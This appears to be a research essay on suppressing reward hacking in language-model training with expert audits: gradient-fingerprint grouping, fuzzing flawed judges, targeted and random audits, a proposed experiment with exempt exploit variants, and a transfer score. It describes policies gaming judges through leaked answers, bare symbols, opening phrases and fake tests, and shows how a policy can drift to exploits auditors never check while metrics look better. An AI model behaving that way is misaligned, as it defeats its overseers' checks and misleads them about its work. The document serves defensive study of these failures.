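An expert who audits only a few outputs per training step can't check every kind of output that the judge accepts. An audit is more useful if its verdict also applies to outputs the expert hasn't read. Researchers have proposed methods that could help a developer choose such audits, but nobody has shown that penalties from audits chosen this way make an unaudited variant rarer. A small model and a judge with a known flaw would be enough to test this.

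### Grouping outputs by their gradients

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, sort outputs by how training on them would change the policy. For each output y to a prompt x, they calculate the gradient of −log π(y | x), which shows how changing each parameter would affect the output's probability. Using every parameter would be slow, so they add small sets of extra parameters to the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, and calculate the gradient only for these. They then compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers and scale it to length 1.

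A clustering algorithm splits these "fingerprints" into two groups. An expert reads the 16 outputs closest to the centre of each group, and the group with more honest outputs among its 16 is treated as the honest group. The remaining outputs get a score based on their distance from the two centres, so 32 verdicts are enough to label thousands of outputs. In the experiments, a language model gave the verdicts in place of an expert.

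The researchers tested the method on mathematics and programming prompts that leaked the answer, where they counted an output as an exploit if it was right only because of the leak. They also tested it on multiple-choice logic questions, where lucky guesses with faulty reasoning counted as exploits. On the programming and logic tasks, the method's F1 score, which balances missed exploits against false alarms, was about 80%, compared with about 60% for the better of two other detectors.

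The group labels were less reliable than the expert's verdicts suggested. In the programming task, the expert judged 94–100% of the inspected outputs in the honest group to be honest, but the group's honest share was 55–59% when estimated by a test that changed the leaked answers. Early in the mathematics run, 36% of the outputs in the exploit group were honest. Penalizing that whole group would have punished those honest outputs too, which risks over-spreading.

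Wang and colleagues used the groups in training to filter data, not to set penalties. They stopped reinforcement learning before exploits dominated, sampled answers with correct final results, discarded those that looked like exploits, and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. The table shows how often the policies solved test problems without relying on a leaked answer.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
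|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| More reinforcement learning, no filter | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the filtered outputs | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without leaks | 48.4% | 36.5% |

Each task had only one loophole, so the results show that a few verdicts can help with unread copies of an exploit, but not whether they help with unseen variants. A new variant could fall into a group that the expert has already labelled honest. In the logic task, a third group appeared by step 25, and splitting the outputs into two then worked less well. Allowing more groups does not always help, since in one mathematics test F1 fell from 75% with two groups to 63% with four.

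The method might still help a developer decide which outputs to penalize. In the learning-theory calculations, a penalty on one output makes another less likely if their gradients point in similar directions, and fingerprints estimate this similarity. Auditing one output from each of several groups might therefore reach more exploits than auditing several from the same group. Nobody has tested this inference in training. The method could also be slow. At the reported 2.82 minutes per output, processing 256 outputs one after another would take about 12 hours.

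### Testing the judge on neighbours of a known exploit

After an audit finds an exploit, the developer can generate similar outputs and run the judge on all of them, without waiting for the policy to write any. Software engineers call this fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to automatic checkers for arithmetic answers, software commands and short programs. Ray paired each faulty checker with a stricter one and counted an output as a candidate exploit if only the faulty checker accepted it.

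Candidates made up 50% of the arithmetic tests, 87% of the command tests and 56% of the programming tests. Ray then rewrote outputs to change their form while still targeting the same bugs, and the shares barely changed, at 51%, 89% and 53%. Penalizing one exact wording would therefore leave many others that still earn reward. When Ray kept only the candidates and altered them again, all the new outputs were candidates too.

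Ray also added checks to the faulty checkers one at a time, in effect testing a series of repairs. The arithmetic checker read the first number it found and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. By the repair test, the 72 answers stopped by the first change are variants of the same exploit. A developer could use such results to choose audits that cover each flaw at least once.

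Most tasks that need an expert have no strict checker, so somebody must verify the candidates. *Gaia2* reduced this work by starting from correct reference solutions and altering them in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid, so each test came with its label. A developer could similarly take a correct page of algebra, change a step and the result, and test whether the judge notices.

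Fuzzing can show which answers a judge accepts, but not whether a policy will write them. Ray did not train a language model, and the closest test used a simple policy that chose among fixed templates. On arithmetic, the policy's average reward from the faulty checker reached 0.97, while the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers. Because each template had its own parameter, the test could not show whether a penalty on one exploit spreads to another through shared features.

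### Targeting most audits and keeping some random

Once a developer can recognize several kinds of exploit, counting the accepted copies of each kind at every step gives an up-to-date measure of exposure. However, exposure leaves out the comparison within each group. Lyu and colleagues tested another score that includes it. If the policy writes an exploit with propensity p, the judge accepts it at a rate f, and the judge accepts a share q of all outputs, the score is

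p(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Calculated before training, this score ranked exploits that took hold above those that did not 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

By recalculating the score during training, a developer could see a change of exploit coming. In one run with two planted exploits, the starting scores were about 0.028 for a lone brace and 0.010 for the opening phrase "Thought process:". Once braces fill the groups, the brace's score falls to zero, while the opening phrase's score stays positive even if the phrase is rare. The developer could then start auditing opening phrases before they take over, but would still have to audit braces, because a score of zero means only that braces have stopped spreading. Nobody has directed audits this way, and the evidence for the score comes from runs without audits.

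Targeted audits can miss kinds of exploit that the developer doesn't know about. Low-pass auditing may similarly never reach the groups with the most accepted outputs. Reserving some audits for a random sample of accepted outputs gives every exploit a chance of being caught.

Suppose the judge accepts 102 of 256 outputs per step and the expert can check five. If four audits are targeted and one is random, every accepted output has at least a 1% chance of an audit. The random audits would find an unknown variant that makes up 0.5% of outputs about once every 80 steps, compared with every 16 steps if all five audits were random.

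The developer must also decide how heavily to penalize an exploit found in the random sample. If only the random audit could catch an exploit, matching the expert's score on average requires a reward of about −101 when it is caught, which makes the reward very noisy. With an ordinary penalty, the exploit would still raise average reward. A developer might therefore use the random audits mainly to discover new kinds of exploit, then target those kinds or repair the judge.

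The closest training test is a single run in which Li and colleagues shifted the audits for the group-level correction toward groups with few accepted outputs, but they did not count variants separately.

### An experiment with one exempt variant

A direct test of transfer needs a judge with a known flaw. To check their setup, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer without a box, and the policy began exploiting it at step 150. A similar judge could accept every answer without mathematics. It would reward symbols, opening phrases and bare claims of correctness equally often, so none of them could become more common than another just because the judge accepted it more often.

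The experiment also needs an exploit of a different flaw as a control. For example, the judge might accept any worked solution that contains a particular code word, even if the result is wrong. Checking for mathematics would not stop this exploit, so it is not a variant of the other three.

Researchers could plant all four exploits by fine-tuning the policy on correct answers, with a few replaced by examples of the exploits. Using the same number of examples for each exploit doesn't guarantee equal exposure. In the runs with two planted exploits, putting braces in 2% of the examples led the policy to write them in about 2.5% of its outputs, while putting empty claims in 1% of the examples led to them in only 0.4–0.6% of outputs. The researchers should therefore sample the fine-tuned policy and adjust the number of examples for each exploit. If the judge always accepts the exploits and the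 policy writes 256 outputs per step, an exposure of 3 to each exploit requires the policy to use it in about 1.2% of outputs.

All runs would start from the same policy and fall into three conditions:

- The expert audits nothing.
- The expert audits all three variants and the control exploit.
- The expert audits two variants, and exempts the third variant and the control exploit.

Repeating the last condition with each variant exempt in turn would show whether the result depends on which variant is exempt. Every audited run should use the same penalty and the same audit rate for eligible outputs, and together these should be strong enough to suppress the audited variants. A program can label every output for measurement, as in the published runs with partial audits. Repeating the experiment with a detector fitted only to the audited variants would test a learned correction.

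One exploit often displaces the others, so an exempt variant could be rare even in a run without audits, and its rate would then have little room to fall. Averaging that rate over the whole run and over many random seeds would reduce this problem.

Existing environments could support a more realistic version. *SimHack* (2026) has two loopholes on the same LeetCode problems. One lets a program define its own tests, and the other checks only the examples printed in the problem. An environment with both loopholes could use different kinds of fake test as variants and programs that handle only the printed examples as the control.

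In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested existing models, without training them, as agents in text games with planted exploits, and detected exploit use automatically. Some games had a hidden file containing the solution, and others had a bug in their code. Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution in 56.3% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.8%, but the two exploited bugs at similar rates (32% and 36%). An experiment with these games would therefore also need to adjust the starting policy to equalize exposure.

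### A transfer score

For an exempt exploit, let r_none be its rate without audits, r_exempt its rate when the expert audits only other exploits, and r_full its rate when the expert audits everything. The transfer score is

T = (r_none − r_exempt) / (r_none − r_full)

A score of 1 means penalties on other exploits reduced this one as much as auditing everything did, 0 means they had no effect, and a negative score means drift. The table gives two invented examples in which opening phrases and the control exploit are exempt.

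| Example and exploit | No audits | Exempt | Everything audited | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: opening phrase | 20% | 12% | 4% | +0.50 |
| Transfer: control exploit | 20% | 19% | 4% | +0.06 |
| Drift: opening phrase | 20% | 30% | 4% | −0.63 |
| Drift: control exploit | 20% | 28% | 4% | −0.50 |

In the transfer example, penalties on symbols and bare claims make opening phrases much rarer but barely affect the control exploit, so the effect is largely specific to variants of the same exploit. If the control exploit had also scored 0.50, the penalties would have suppressed exploits in general. In the drift example, both exempt exploits become more common as the audited ones become rarer.

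The control is also useful when both scores are negative. If opening phrases scored −0.10 and the control exploit −0.60, something the phrases share with the audited variants probably held them back, though not enough to make them rarer. Researchers could also measure how similar the variants' gradients are before training and test whether that similarity predicts the scores. If it did, developers would have better reason to choose audits by gradient group.

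To measure over-spreading, the researchers should track correct answers that resemble the exploits, such as single-number answers. They should compare these answers' share of correct outputs in runs with and without audits. Comparing their share of all outputs could be misleading, because exploits crowd out every kind of correct answer in runs without audits. If single-number answers make up 10% of correct outputs without audits but 3% with them, the penalties have probably spread to short answers in general. The researchers should also report the overall rate of correct outputs, since it could fall while this share stays the same.

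### How many audits and runs are enough

If exploits make up a share r of a policy's outputs, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). This chance is 5% when rn is about 3, so an expert who finds no exploits in n audits can say with 95% confidence that r is below about 3/n. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits with no exploits found. If the expert finds one exploit in those 3,000 audits, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

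At five audits per step, 3,000 audits would take 600 steps, and the policy would change in the meantime. To test one version of the policy, the developer should stop training and sample from that version. Every exploit is an accepted output, so auditing only accepted outputs reduces the number of audits needed. If the judge accepts 40% of outputs, 1,200 audits of accepted outputs that find no exploits are enough to bound the exploit rate among all outputs at 0.1%.

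Measuring the transfer score also requires enough training runs. Suppose an exploit's rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, roughly the spread in Li and colleagues' runs with random audits. With five seeds per condition and the rates in the transfer example, the score's standard error would be about 0.27, so a score of 0.50 would be compatible with no transfer. Twenty seeds per condition would lower the standard error to about 0.14.

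The experiment has five conditions, counting each choice of exempt variant separately, and would need 100 runs. Lyu and colleagues report an average of 4.8 hours per main run. At that rate, the experiment would take 480 hours on one graphics processor, about twice the total for their study. A programmed judge would probably be faster than their language-model judges.

### Results that can be mistaken for transfer

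Two numbers a developer would normally watch can improve while the policy drifts. Suppose the expert audits bare symbols but never opening phrases, and the policy changes as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 30% | 30% |
| Bare symbols, audited | 20% | 1% |
| Opening phrases, exempt | 5% | 39% |
| Outputs accepted by the judge | 55% | 70% |
| All exploits | 25% | 40% |

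The judge's average score rises because the judge rewards opening phrases as much as correct solutions. At the same audit rate, the expert catches 95% fewer exploits because the policy has moved to exploits that the expert never checks. Moya and colleagues proved that recording more of the judge's verdicts would not solve the problem.

If the expert audits a random sample of all accepted outputs, a fall in the share that are exploits is good evidence that the policy is relying less on them. But it isn't evidence that penalties transfer between variants, because the expert penalizes every variant. For example, opening phrases might have become rarer because of their own penalties, not those on symbols. Exempting opening phrases from penalties rules out that explanation, but a comparison run without audits is still necessary, because another exploit might have displaced the phrases anyway.
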